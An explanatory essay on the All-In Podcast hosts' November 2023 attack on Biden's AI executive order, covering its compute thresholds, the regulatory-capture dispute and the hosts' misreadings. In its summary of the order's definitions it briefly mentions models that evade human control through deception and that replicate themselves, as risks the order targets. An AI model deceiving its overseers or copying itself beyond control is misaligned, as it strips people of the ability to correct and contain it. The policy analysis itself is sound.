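# The All-In Podcast's Attack on Biden's AI Executive Order, November 2023

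## The executive order and the hosts' earlier views on AI regulation

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Four days later the All-In Podcast, an American show about business, technology and politics, spent about twenty minutes on it in the episode *Real estate chaos, WeWork bankruptcy, Biden regulates AI, Ukraine's “Cronkite Moment”*. David Sacks, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Friedberg all attacked the order. Palihapitiya agreed that the order would look "medieval" in two or three years, according to All-In Predictions (2025), a website that collects and scores the hosts' forecasts. The fourth host, Jason Calacanis, had taken the week off.

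### The show and its hosts

The four men began recording together in 2020, and All-In bills them as "industry veterans, degenerate gamblers & besties". All four made their money by founding or financing technology companies. Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace-messaging company Yammer, which Microsoft bought in 2012, and then co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in business software. Palihapitiya ran user growth at Facebook before founding the investment firm Social Capital. Friedberg founded the Climate Corporation, a weather-data business for farmers that Monsanto bought in 2013, and went on to run The Production Board, which starts and funds companies in food, agriculture and the life sciences. Calacanis sold a blog network to AOL and invested early in Uber.

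Venture investors buy stakes in young companies and profit when those companies take business from established ones. A rule that makes entry more expensive threatens their returns, so the hosts had a financial interest in the argument, though this doesn't settle who is right. Palihapitiya's firm, Social Capital, had invested early in Groq, a designer of AI chips, yet he said at the start of the 3 November episode that in AI he felt "on the sidelines looking in", whereas he had been deeply involved in social media and business software. In April 2023, according to All-In Predictions' *AutoGPT's massive potential and risk, AI regulation, Bob Lee/SF update* (2025), he contrasted his own $1 billion fund with the $50 million that might be the right amount to invest over the next four years, now that AI had made companies so much cheaper to start.

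### What the order required

A US president uses an executive order to direct federal departments and agencies. The order has legal force only where the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president the necessary power, so it cannot create a statute or appropriate money. Because the decision is the president's own, a successor can withdraw the order with a signature, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025. A regulation that an agency had completed under the order would have been slower to undo, since repeal normally requires new public notice and comment.

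Most of the 36 pages of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) consist of instructions to officials, such as to write guidelines, study risks or recruit specialists. Section 4.2, however, applied to private companies, so Biden needed a statute to support it. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from it. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports.

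The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities counted even if safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

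Such a company had to keep the government informed about its current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters, which anyone who obtains them can copy and run) and how it protected them. It had to share the results of red-team testing, in which testers look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities, and describe what it had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance was ready, a company had to report the results of any tests it had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's capacity to replicate itself.

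The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

A definition that turns on what a model could be modified to do is hard to apply before the model exists. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and to update them regularly, and the order supplied interim compute thresholds for the meantime:

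| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | more than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | more than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters in one data centre, with fast internal networking | capacity of 10^20 operations per second |

The order used the 10^26 figure again in a provision on foreign customers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules, under a separate emergency-powers law, requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who rented their machines for a training run of that size.

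Section 4.2 contained no licensing requirement. A company could train a model above the threshold, file its reports, disclose alarming test results and still release the model, because the section gave the Commerce Department no power to block it. The order did move towards binding rules in one area, critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Section 4.3 directed officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory there "through regulatory or other appropriate action". This gave some support to the fear that reporting requirements would lead to further regulation.

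How high was the threshold? A standard estimate puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters, had 70 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

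6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

Llama 2's training computation was about 1/120 of the 10^26 threshold. A model of the same size would have had to train on about 238 trillion tokens to reach it. The biological threshold was much lower. A model that used as much computation as Llama 2, but trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences, would have exceeded it by a factor of more than eight.

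A cluster at the reporting limit of 10^20 operations per second, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs leave much of a cluster's capacity unused, and at 40 per cent of full speed the job would take 29 days. At full speed, the same cluster could have trained Llama 2 in two hours and twenty minutes.

In November 2023, a start-up training a general model on the scale of Llama 2 did not have to report to the government under section 4.2. That could change, because the reporting thresholds were interim and the Commerce Department could lower them without congressional approval.

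### Regulatory capture

The hosts' main charge against the order, and against most proposals to regulate AI, was regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests rather than the public's, often by keeping competitors out. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule seek out regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

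Regulation can favour established firms partly because many compliance costs are fixed. A company needs lawyers, testers and record-keeping whether it has ten customers or ten million. If these cost every AI developer $2 million a year, a start-up with a budget of $10 million would spend a fifth of it on compliance. A laboratory that spends $10 billion would use 0.02 per cent, and might find the expense worthwhile if the rule left it with fewer rivals. Established firms also have better access to officials, who need people who understand the new technology they must regulate. Most of those people work for established firms, which can send staff to every consultation and tend to propose rules that match what they already do.

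Neither part makes capture inevitable. A threshold can spare small firms the fixed costs, as the one in section 4.2 did at first. Regulation can also target the incumbents. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in the New York Times in the spring of 2023 that AI needed regulation to preserve competition, as the technology news site The Information reported at the time. Biden took up the same theme in his order's statement of principles, where he promised a market open to "small developers and entrepreneurs" and named dominant firms' control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data as a risk to it.

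### What the hosts had said before November 2023

The hosts disagreed about AI regulation in the spring of 2023. On the 14 April episode, Palihapitiya said he wanted the United States to have "a domestic organization that protects us" from AI, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may be sold. He expected Europe, Canada, Japan and China to each have their own body and to impose similar guardrails. He wanted this partly because of how fast AI was improving. He said it was getting better every two or three days, so six months of AI progress amounted to ten or twelve years of progress in other technologies.

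Sacks objected within seconds that an approval body would be "beneficial only for political insiders", who would get their projects approved while innovation elsewhere stopped. A few minutes earlier, he had warned that "racing to create a new FDA" would destroy American innovation and that other countries would not slow down. On crime, he expected the police to have their own AI tools, good enough to spot someone building fraudulent websites in bulk. According to an automated summary on Summify, Friedberg and Sacks were among the sceptics who thought it too early to regulate a technology whose potential nobody yet understood.

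Palihapitiya then made his case in an opinion piece for The Information, *The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. The *Regulation* page of his research site dates his copy to 9 May 2023. He addressed the piece to people in technology who "balk at the mere mention of government regulation". He disagreed with them, arguing that transparent, accountable and expert oversight had historically helped economies grow, even where governments introduced it late or did it badly at first. He called regulation "a necessary and proven boundary condition of capitalism" and wanted federal oversight of AI both to keep people safe and to let the technology spread sustainably.

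A week later the most prominent incumbent asked for something similar. On 16 May Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified to a Senate subcommittee and proposed a new federal agency to license the training of powerful models. Two days later, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for an agency to oversee internet platforms, including ChatGPT. One observer described the proposed agency as a kind of FDA. The comparison was loose, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) later asked whether people used "FDA-style" to mean a licensing process, a screening process, or any rule that requires experiments and testing. Only some of these would let officials keep a product off the market. If Palihapitiya meant the power the FDA holds over medicines, he was asking in the spring for much more than Biden ordered in the autumn.

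The hosts discussed the testimony on 19 May and were still divided. "Sam just went straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture", Sacks said, according to All-In Podcast Summary's *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential, big pharma bundling* (2023). In this view, OpenAI was ahead and wanted a licence that its competitors would struggle to get. Palihapitiya again supported thoughtful oversight. He found it telling that Silicon Valley was, for once, more cautious about a technology than Wall Street.

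Friedberg's objection was practical. He doubted that any agency could keep track of AI models as they became smaller and more widespread. All-In Predictions' page on the same episode (2025) credits him with predicting that within five or ten years, "once these models all move on to the edge of the network" (onto people's own devices), nobody would be able to audit and approve what was running on which machine. Summify's summary of the episode records a comparison with auditing every upgrade to Linux, the free operating system that volunteers and companies around the world constantly modify. This is a serious argument against licensing the use of models, but it has less force against section 4.2, which dealt with training the very largest ones. A cluster at the reporting limit would have held something like 100,000 of the best AI chips of 2023, far more than anyone could run at home.

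Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark and an early investor in Uber, made Sacks's argument at greater length in September 2023 at the All-In Summit, the podcast's annual conference, in Los Angeles. His talk on regulatory capture was titled *2,851 Miles*, after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. He based it on cases from outside AI. He said that telephone companies had lobbied against cheap city-run wireless networks, that a large supplier of electronic health records had profited from federal rules and subsidies for them, and that American regulators had kept out inexpensive Covid tests that Europeans could buy in shops. He then argued that leading AI companies were seeking regulation while open models threatened their business.

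The talk appealed to investors. Elad Gil recommended it to readers of *AI Regulation*, an essay he was just finishing, in which he argued that it was too early to regulate AI. Gil wrote that ChatGPT was about nine months old and that the harms people cited, from misinformation to chemical attacks, had either not happened or were no more frequent than before. He allowed that some regulation works, such as the FDA's oversight of food.

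## What the three hosts said on 3 November 2023

Friedberg introduced the subject about 46 minutes into the episode, dismissing most talk of AI destroying the world as "fear porn". The hosts discussed the order for just over 21 minutes and returned to AI briefly before signing off. Calacanis was absent. The automatic transcript of All-In's *E152* has no speaker labels, but the hosts often address each other by name, and All-In Predictions attributes several of the longer passages. If the speaker is still unclear, the remark is credited to "one host".

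All three disliked the order, though they wanted different things in its place. Several of the rules they objected to were not in it.

### Outcomes and methods

Friedberg mainly argued that officials should regulate "outcomes and applications" rather than "systems and methods". He gave the example of fraud. A court can decide whether a defendant broke a law against using software to impersonate someone. But a rule about a model's size or design burdens people who have harmed nobody, and it soon goes out of date. The transformer, the design behind current language models, had appeared only in 2017, and Friedberg thought the industry was still in its "first inning". All-In Predictions attributes to him the prediction that the order would look like "medieval literature" in three years.

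To show the problem, he read out part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model and complained that none of it described "endpoints". He stopped before the end of the sentence, which in the Federal Register goes on to describe the dangerous abilities that concerned the order's drafters. Those abilities are much closer to outcomes than he allowed. His complaint applies better to the interim threshold of 10^26 operations, which measures the computation used to train a model and is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

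Punishing harm after the event also has limits, because it works only when the authorities can find the culprit and the culprit can pay for the damage. Neither is likely if someone uses a model to start an epidemic. Friedberg's approach makes more sense for everyday fraud, and Biden partly shared it. He promised in section 2 of the order to enforce existing consumer protection laws, while adding new safeguards.

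Friedberg and Palihapitiya thought that the number of parameters determined who had to deal with the government. Friedberg described it as a limit on size, above which officials would "come in and check your software". Palihapitiya believed that a company had to report itself once its model passed a certain count, and asked why that number mattered. The order set no maximum size. "Tens of billions of parameters" was only one of several conditions in a definition, all of which a model had to meet, and the interim reporting duty depended on computation. Llama 2 had enough parameters to meet that one condition, but it was trained with far too little computation to trigger the reporting duty.

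Friedberg also said that the order "largely demands voluntary action" from technology companies, which would submit their models and tools for review. Compliance was voluntary for most companies, which could ignore the guidelines that Biden requested from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But in section 4.2, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to "require" reports from the developers of the largest models. Those developers had to submit information about their models, but not the models themselves.

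### Inspectors, watermarks and foreign customers

Friedberg said that every federal agency would get a chief AI officer to regulate how private companies build software. Under Section 10.1(b), these officers would coordinate their own agency's use of AI, promote innovation within the agency and manage the risks. An official at the Department of Agriculture who wanted to use a chatbot might have to consult one, but a software company would not have to.

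One of Sacks's co-hosts claimed that agencies could now "go into private servers and run audits", and that the government had never had such access before. Section 4.2 required companies to give officials reports but did not authorize inspections of their machines. Biden also asked NIST for guidance on auditing AI capabilities, but such guidance does not give anyone the right to enter a company's premises. The Defense Production Act had already allowed presidents to inspect companies' records and premises since 1950, a power that section 4.2 did not use.

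Friedberg's objection to watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI-made content, included a good question and a mistake. He asked what counts as AI content when people have edited photographs in Photoshop for 30 years, nearly all recorded music passes through a digital processor and Pixar makes entire films on computers. He also asked whether a picture would still count if software had generated only 98 per cent of it. The order's definition of synthetic content didn't settle this, because it covered anything "significantly modified or generated by algorithms" without explaining "significantly".

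He wrongly thought that all AI content would need a watermark, and called this one of the most outlandish infringements of free speech he had seen. Section 4.5 gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing methods of labelling and detecting synthetic content, and another 180 to write guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label the material they publish. This process could take up to about twenty months, and it would not require any private person to label anything. Biden did say he wanted Americans to be able to tell when content was AI-generated, so a wider rule might have followed, but it would have needed a separate decision and a legal basis.

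One host added that models would have to account for diversity, equity and inclusion. Section 7 of the order directed officials to act against discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring, housing and public benefits, but it set no diversity, equity or inclusion requirements for building a model.

The hosts also misread section 4.2(c), on foreign customers of cloud services. One of them read out most of the relevant sentence and concluded that Amazon would have to "file a TPS report" (a pointless form in the comedy *Office Space*) whenever a foreigner used its service. The proposed rule was to cover only foreigners who trained very large models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

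Nobody on the show mentioned Section 4.2(d), which would have supported the hosts' argument better. It required the department to propose identity checks on every foreigner who opened an account through a foreign reseller of American cloud services, whatever the account was for. The reseller would have to keep names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, which was a real burden on ordinary customers.

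One host asked whether the rule would catch a foreigner working at Facebook on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers. It would not, because the order took its definition of a foreign person from an order Trump had signed on his last full day in office in January 2021, and that definition excludes anyone located in the United States. The hosts went on to argue that companies could not win, because they would create a security threat if they employed foreigners and violate civil rights if they didn't. For the civil rights claim, they cited the Justice Department's lawsuit accusing SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum. But section 4.2(c) covered customers, not hiring. One host acknowledged that Biden had told officials in section 5.1 to speed up visas for AI specialists.

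### Who the hosts thought had written the order

Palihapitiya called it a "kitchen sink" order. He had met Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and later Schumer's staff, and he believed that a focused effort had become incoherent as more important people joined in. According to All-In Predictions, he thought "anybody who had the ear of the people writing this" could get something added. He was right that the order was broad, since it included instructions on patents, veterans' health care, robocalls, tenant screening and the electricity grid. His account of the drafting is weaker, because Schumer was working on legislation and the White House produced the order separately.

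Sacks accused lobbyists and powerful people from large technology companies of demanding rules that would benefit them and "keep out new entrants". He said open-source software would be one of the main targets, because a company like OpenAI, which no longer published its leading models, would want to "pull up the ladder" before free alternatives gained momentum. He did not identify a meeting or a clause that a lobbyist had secured.

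The order had little direct effect on open-weight models, and publishing a model's weights remained legal. Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on models whose weights are widely available. The report was to cover their risks and benefits, including their value for safety research, and make recommendations on "voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms". The reporting duty in section 4.2 applied to open and closed models alike, although its questions about protecting weights suited companies that keep them secret. Sacks was wrong to suggest that the order already restricted open models, but he had reason to fear future restrictions because Biden had asked for regulatory options.

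The hosts did not entirely agree about open models either. One thanked Mark Zuckerberg for releasing Llama 2. Another objected that Meta's licence required companies with more than about 700 million users to ask for permission, and preferred models from Mistral, a French start-up.

Sacks said Biden had grown more worried about AI after watching the latest *Mission: Impossible*, in which the villain is a sentient AI, and he took this as further support for his suspicions. A co-host asked whether the story was true, and it more or less was. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, had watched *Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David, the presidential retreat, and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about". In the opening minutes, the AI, called the Entity, sinks a submarine and kills its crew.

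Fortune (2023) reported that the film had "helped inspire" the order. This goes further than Reed's remark, which implied that Biden was already worried. *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023), an article on the same interview, mentions Biden's concern about fake images of himself and cloned voices. The Independent adds that he had met his science advisers twice about AI and raised it at two cabinet meetings. The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *Managing ‘A.I.’ Risks*, took the film remark as tongue-in-cheek and complained that people were using it out of context.

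Sacks inferred that the White House was putting the story out because it did not want to admit that lobbyists had shaped the order. He offered no evidence for this, and the Independent's account of Reed's interview counts against it. The account also describes several gatherings at which Biden questioned technology executives about what AI could do, which an administration trying to hide its contact with the industry would hardly have mentioned. The film is not evidence of whether the industry got what it wanted from that contact.

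### A single agency for software

Sacks predicted that many agencies would write overlapping rules for AI, and that companies would eventually "cry uncle" and beg for a single regulator. All-In Predictions records that he expected the result to be a "federal software commission" modelled on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the FDA. He thought it would end up governing all software, because every Silicon Valley technology company planned to use AI and nobody could say where AI stopped and other software began. He saw an early sign of such a regulator in calls by Altman and others for an AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission.

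The order's definitions gave him some support. An "AI system" included any software that used AI, even in part, and AI meant any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so an ordinary spam filter would qualify. The reporting requirements covered far fewer models, but officials could apply the broad definition to much of their other work. Chilson told a House committee that the order would probably burden "software development generally" (*Chilson Testimony*, 2024).

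Sacks was less careful about who would write the rules. He first described a new committee on which 29 parts of the government would coordinate. A few minutes later he spoke of "29 different agencies promulgating the regulations". Section 12 created a White House AI Council to coordinate policy and gave it no power to regulate companies. The council's membership list has 29 entries, made up of 28 named officials and a catch-all for anyone the chair might add. Some of the 28, such as the vice president's chief of staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, do not write rules for software companies.

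The list does not include the FCC or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two regulators that Sacks believed Biden had ordered to act. Both are independent agencies, and Biden only "encouraged" them to consider what they might do. He suggested that the FTC use its powers to keep the AI market competitive, which would not favour the incumbents.

Even so, Sacks was right that the order would produce a lot of official activity. The health department had a year to develop a strategy for regulating AI in drug development. The Labor Department also had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening. His best evidence was in section 4.4, which none of the hosts cited. It required the Department of Homeland Security to study models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to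 recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of them. Such recommendations could have led to the licensing Sacks feared.

Some specialists shared the concern about overlap. In a discussion published by JD Supra, *AI innovation or AI regulation?*, a lawyer saw "a real risk" that six to twelve agencies would issue overlapping guidance, perhaps based on different information. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that parts of the order made possible a new regulatory regime without clear authority from Congress. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a compilation of responses from that week, described critics as horrified by what amounted to requests for government reports and "very mild reporting requirements" for a few giant companies. That was a fair description of the order on the day Biden signed it, but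 Sacks was mostly predicting what would come later.

His prediction required several more steps, and Biden could not take the last one himself. A president can create a council inside the White House, but only Congress can set up a commission with new powers over private software. Friedberg had also said at the start of the discussion that the next administration could overturn the order "very quickly and easily", and he was right about the law. If a new president withdrew the order early enough, many of the overlapping rules would never exist, and companies would have much less reason to beg for a single agency.

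One co-host called Sacks's theory "genius" and asked whether the drafters had deliberately created confusion to make the industry give in. Sacks doubted it was "that conscious". He blamed politicians who believed they were wise enough to guide the economy, or who saw regulation as a way to get campaign contributions. The programme notes to All-In's *E152* (2023) nonetheless advertise the segment with the phrase "confusion over clarity as a strategy".

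Palihapitiya still wanted something like the agency that Sacks was warning about. Sacks had just used the FDA as an example of how an industry ends up asking Washington for permission, and Palihapitiya replied that the FDA was "probably the best" model for certain uses of AI. He would treat most AI as ordinary software but require a few specific kinds of business to test their products in a sandbox, a controlled setting where others could examine them, before putting them on the market. He said these businesses were easy to define but did not define them. His plan covered less than the order but was stricter, because it would require some companies to pass a test before launch and section 4.2 did not.

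### What the United States stood to lose

Friedberg warned that India, China, Singapore and others would get "well ahead" if Washington told American companies how to build their models. Sacks agreed. He listed debt, crime and foreign wars as signs of national decline, and said leadership in new technology was the one exception. He credited that leadership to private investors willing to lose their money on nine companies out of ten, and to a software industry in which "two guys in a garage" could start without permission.

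Those two people had little to fear from section 4.2, since they could not have afforded a training run anywhere near the threshold. They might have gained from other parts of the order, which set up a pilot programme to share computing power and data with researchers and directed support to small businesses that use AI. The comparison with China was also weaker than it sounded, because since August 2023 the Chinese government had required security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, a heavier demand than anything in section 4.2. Heavy regulation can drive investment abroad, but neither host estimated what this order would cost, and without an estimate nobody can tell whether it would have slowed American companies.

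### "Pre-crime" and the case for waiting

Sacks had first complained that the government had convicted AI of a "pre-crime". The term comes from *Minority Report*, a story and film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. He said Biden had listed a "parade of horribles" and then offered the government's guidance as the way to avoid them.

Sacks took a historical comparison from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive who had attacked the order in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. Sinofsky had gone back to his old books about computers, with titles such as *The Assault on Privacy* and *The Rise of the Computer State*. The books predicted disaster, but no president issued an order to guide the microprocessor, and the personal computer flourished. Sacks said that if a president had issued one, IBM would have been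 delighted to help write the rules. Fear of computer databases did help bring about the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricted how federal agencies handle personal records. But the law didn't regulate computer makers, so Sacks's comparison largely holds.

The accusation of punishing AI in advance is harder to defend. Biden listed benefits alongside the dangers, and he said some harm, such as discrimination by automated systems, had already happened. Requiring companies to report is also very different from convicting them. Governments inspect aircraft and test medicines before anyone has been hurt, and Palihapitiya's sandbox would have worked the same way, although he too complained that companies would be "pre guilty".

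The hosts returned to the argument at the end of the show. One said that programmers had been using statistics and software to make predictions from data since the 1960s, and that AI was the latest name for this. Another answered that the present was different because investment, better hardware and better models were together producing a 400-fold improvement every year. He could understand why people wanted "to get a handle on this", but he had yet to see a proven use that made anyone ten times as productive. One of the hosts concluded that regulation was premature and that it would be better to "let the cake bake", so that people could see the problems instead of guessing at them and the industry had time to find its own solutions.

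This argument has considerable merit, because early rules rest on guesses and a bad rule can outlast the conditions that produced it. Pixel Envy accepted that rules can hamper a young industry but thought that waiting too long was worse. Many of the companies already selling AI products were among the most valuable businesses in the world. The longer a government waits, the more money such companies have to spend on influencing the law. That should have troubled Sacks in particular, since he believed the incumbents were already powerful enough to write the rules for themselves.

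Waiting for problems to appear also depends on someone noticing them. A developer's private tests may be the first to reveal that a model can help make a biological weapon, and without a duty to report, the developer can keep the results to itself. Section 4.2 would have given officials those results while leaving the company free to continue its work. None of the hosts considered that this reporting might help determine whether stricter rules were needed.

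## The dispute over regulatory capture and the evidence

The All-In segment drew very little published response. Calacanis gave his opinion of the order for about four minutes on another of his shows, This Week in Startups, on 8 November 2023 (*Uber profitable again, SBF guilty, Biden's AI EO + Motive's John Habeck*, 2023). The programme notes don't show whether he agreed with his co-hosts. But many investors and founders made the same arguments as the hosts that week, and others responded to those arguments.

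### The case for capture

Sinofsky made the charge in most detail in Hardcore Software, the essay from which Sacks took his comparison with the early computer industry. He asked readers to imagine officials in the 1970s limiting the speed of microprocessors or letting only IBM build large databases. In this scenario, IBM also helps write the database rules, so it starts ahead and knows all the regulators, while smaller firms must keep their databases small or accept obligations they cannot afford.

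The order set no such cap. Sinofsky also mentioned encryption, which is a closer precedent because it really happened. In the 1990s the American government restricted software exports based on the length of their encryption keys, and faster computers soon made the permitted keys easy to break. Sinofsky expected fixed numbers such as 10^26 to age just as badly.

His argument about procedure was stronger. When Congress writes a law, its hearings and amendments leave a record, and opponents can testify. White House staff can draft an executive order in private, so outsiders cannot easily find out who asked for what. This makes capture easier, but also harder to prove. Sinofsky wrote that he had "no idea" where the thresholds came from, then guessed that witnesses before Congress had proposed numbers that would not disturb their own plans. His guess is doubtful, because the companies with the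 largest training budgets would be the first to cross any threshold.

In *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business strategy newsletter Stratechery, looked for a motive behind the warnings about AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Thompson counted 81 signatories from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic and seven from Microsoft. Meta, which released its models openly, had two junior signatories, and Apple and Amazon had none. He concluded that the early winners in AI were the most eager to alarm Washington, and that regulation would hold back their competitors.

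The count fits Thompson's theory less well than he suggested. Google supplied the most names, but he described it as slow to release products and attributed its signatures to a wish to slow everyone down. If companies have reason to sign whether they lead or lag, the count is weak evidence of their motives. The statement's most prominent signatories also included academics, such as Yoshua Bengio, who had no leading product to protect. Thompson also wrote that companies could exceed the order's limits if they were "registered and approved", but the order did not require approval.

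*The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024) recounts that academics, investors and heads of AI start-ups published an open letter to Biden on 3 November, the day of the broadcast. They feared that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model would cover small companies and open-source developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent the letter, according to the Washington Post's *Big Tech wants AI regulation. The rest of Silicon Valley is skeptical* (2023). The version in the Press Herald names Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify among the signatories. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed, according to JD Supra, so the critics included a senior figure from at least one of the largest technology companies.

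The critics had their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz, where Sinofsky was a board partner, led a large investment in Mistral the following month.

Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI laboratory, objected to the order the day after Biden signed it. Ng (2023) agreed that AI applications needed laws but thought it was a mistake to base reporting requirements on a threshold for training computation. "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch", he wrote, and he expected small companies without compliance departments to cross the threshold eventually. He conceded that the order was not yet stifling start-ups or open source, but thought it was "a step in that direction".

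### The replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had read the whole order, thought most of the alarm was misplaced. In *On the Executive Order* (2023), he found "very little here in the way of concrete action", only a foundation for possible action later. He thought the compute thresholds were reasonable but the order's definition of AI was far too broad in some respects and too narrow in others.

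A more surprising defence came from supporters of open models. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani sorted the policies that might affect openness into six groups and found provisions from five in the order. It left out licensing and liability, the group they considered most hostile to open models. A developer liable for every misuse of a model cannot safely publish its weights, because it cannot control how people use them after release. The three researchers also welcomed the order's provisions on competition and shared computing power, and judged it good news for openness on balance. The New Atlantis' *A President’s Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which favoured limited government, also credited Biden with avoiding the most aggressive proposals, though it objected to his use of the Defense Production Act.

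Critics and defenders disagreed most sharply about whether to regulate models at all. Like Friedberg, Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, argued for regulating applications. He pointed out that someone could build a murderous robot from a small object-recognition program, an ethnicity classifier and a gun mounted on a mechanical dog. The system would need fewer than 100 million parameters and a tiny fraction of the computation a language model requires, so it would fall below a compute threshold.

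Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replied to this kind of argument that nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, because new abilities appear unpredictably during training. A threshold confines official attention to a few laboratories, and Hammond called it "the light-touch approach". Policing applications could be more intrusive, since officials would have to watch what millions of people did with their software. The two positions are compatible, because weapons and murder laws already cover Fan's robot, while Hammond was concerned with models whose dangers even their developers have not yet discovered.

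Ian Betteridge, a technology journalist, attacked Sinofsky's assumption that innovation should come first. In a reply quoted by Pixel Envy, he pointed out that people aren't allowed to run an experimental nuclear reactor in the middle of a city or do dangerous chemistry in a garage. Such rules stifle innovation, he wrote, and "all of them are entirely justified". His examples counter the claim that governments never restrict research in advance, but they don't show that language models belong in the same category as reactors, which was the point in dispute.

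The critics' strongest reply was that reporting duties tend to grow. Several cited the American boards that review research on human subjects, which began as a safeguard against abusive experiments and came to delay harmless surveys. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expected agencies to turn voluntary guidelines gradually into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime". Narayanan and his co-authors conceded that the register of large models might lead to licensing. Mowshowitz, a prominent defender of the modest reporting rule, openly hoped that stronger controls would follow, which gave opponents good reason to look beyond the present text.

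### Who shaped the order

Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, led the work on the order, and large technology companies had little reason to consider him an ally. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* (2023), a Politico profile, describes a mug on his desk with the names of three leading advocates of antitrust action against those companies, all of whom joined the administration. In 2020 he had co-written an essay demanding repeal of the law that protects internet platforms from liability for users' posts. In the spring of 2023 he invited Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that Reed had helped set up, to explain what generative AI might do. The meeting strengthened his belief that the technology would disrupt American life.

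The same profile contains the best evidence for industry influence. In May 2023 the White House summoned the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and asked them to return within a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies on voluntary commitments, which the White House announced in July. These included outside testing of new models, security for model weights and ways of marking AI-generated content. The order later covered all three subjects, and section 4.2 required developers to report on the first two. The largest companies had therefore helped define good practice before Biden made some of it a legal duty. They could also comply more easily than a newcomer because they had already agreed to do much of what the reports covered.

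OpenAI and Microsoft did not get everything they asked for. Altman had proposed licensing in May, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Congress that an independent government body should license AI. Biden instead imposed a duty to file reports, which would protect them from competitors much less than licensing. The Washington Times (2023) reported attacks on the order from NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* described the result as "the guardrails they asked for". Both accounts can be right, because a trade group may oppose rules that some of its members are prepared to accept.

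More than 450 organisations reported lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, a small amount for Washington. These figures show how many groups wanted influence, but not which of them, if any, obtained a clause in the order. Many of the groups were companies that opposed new rules.

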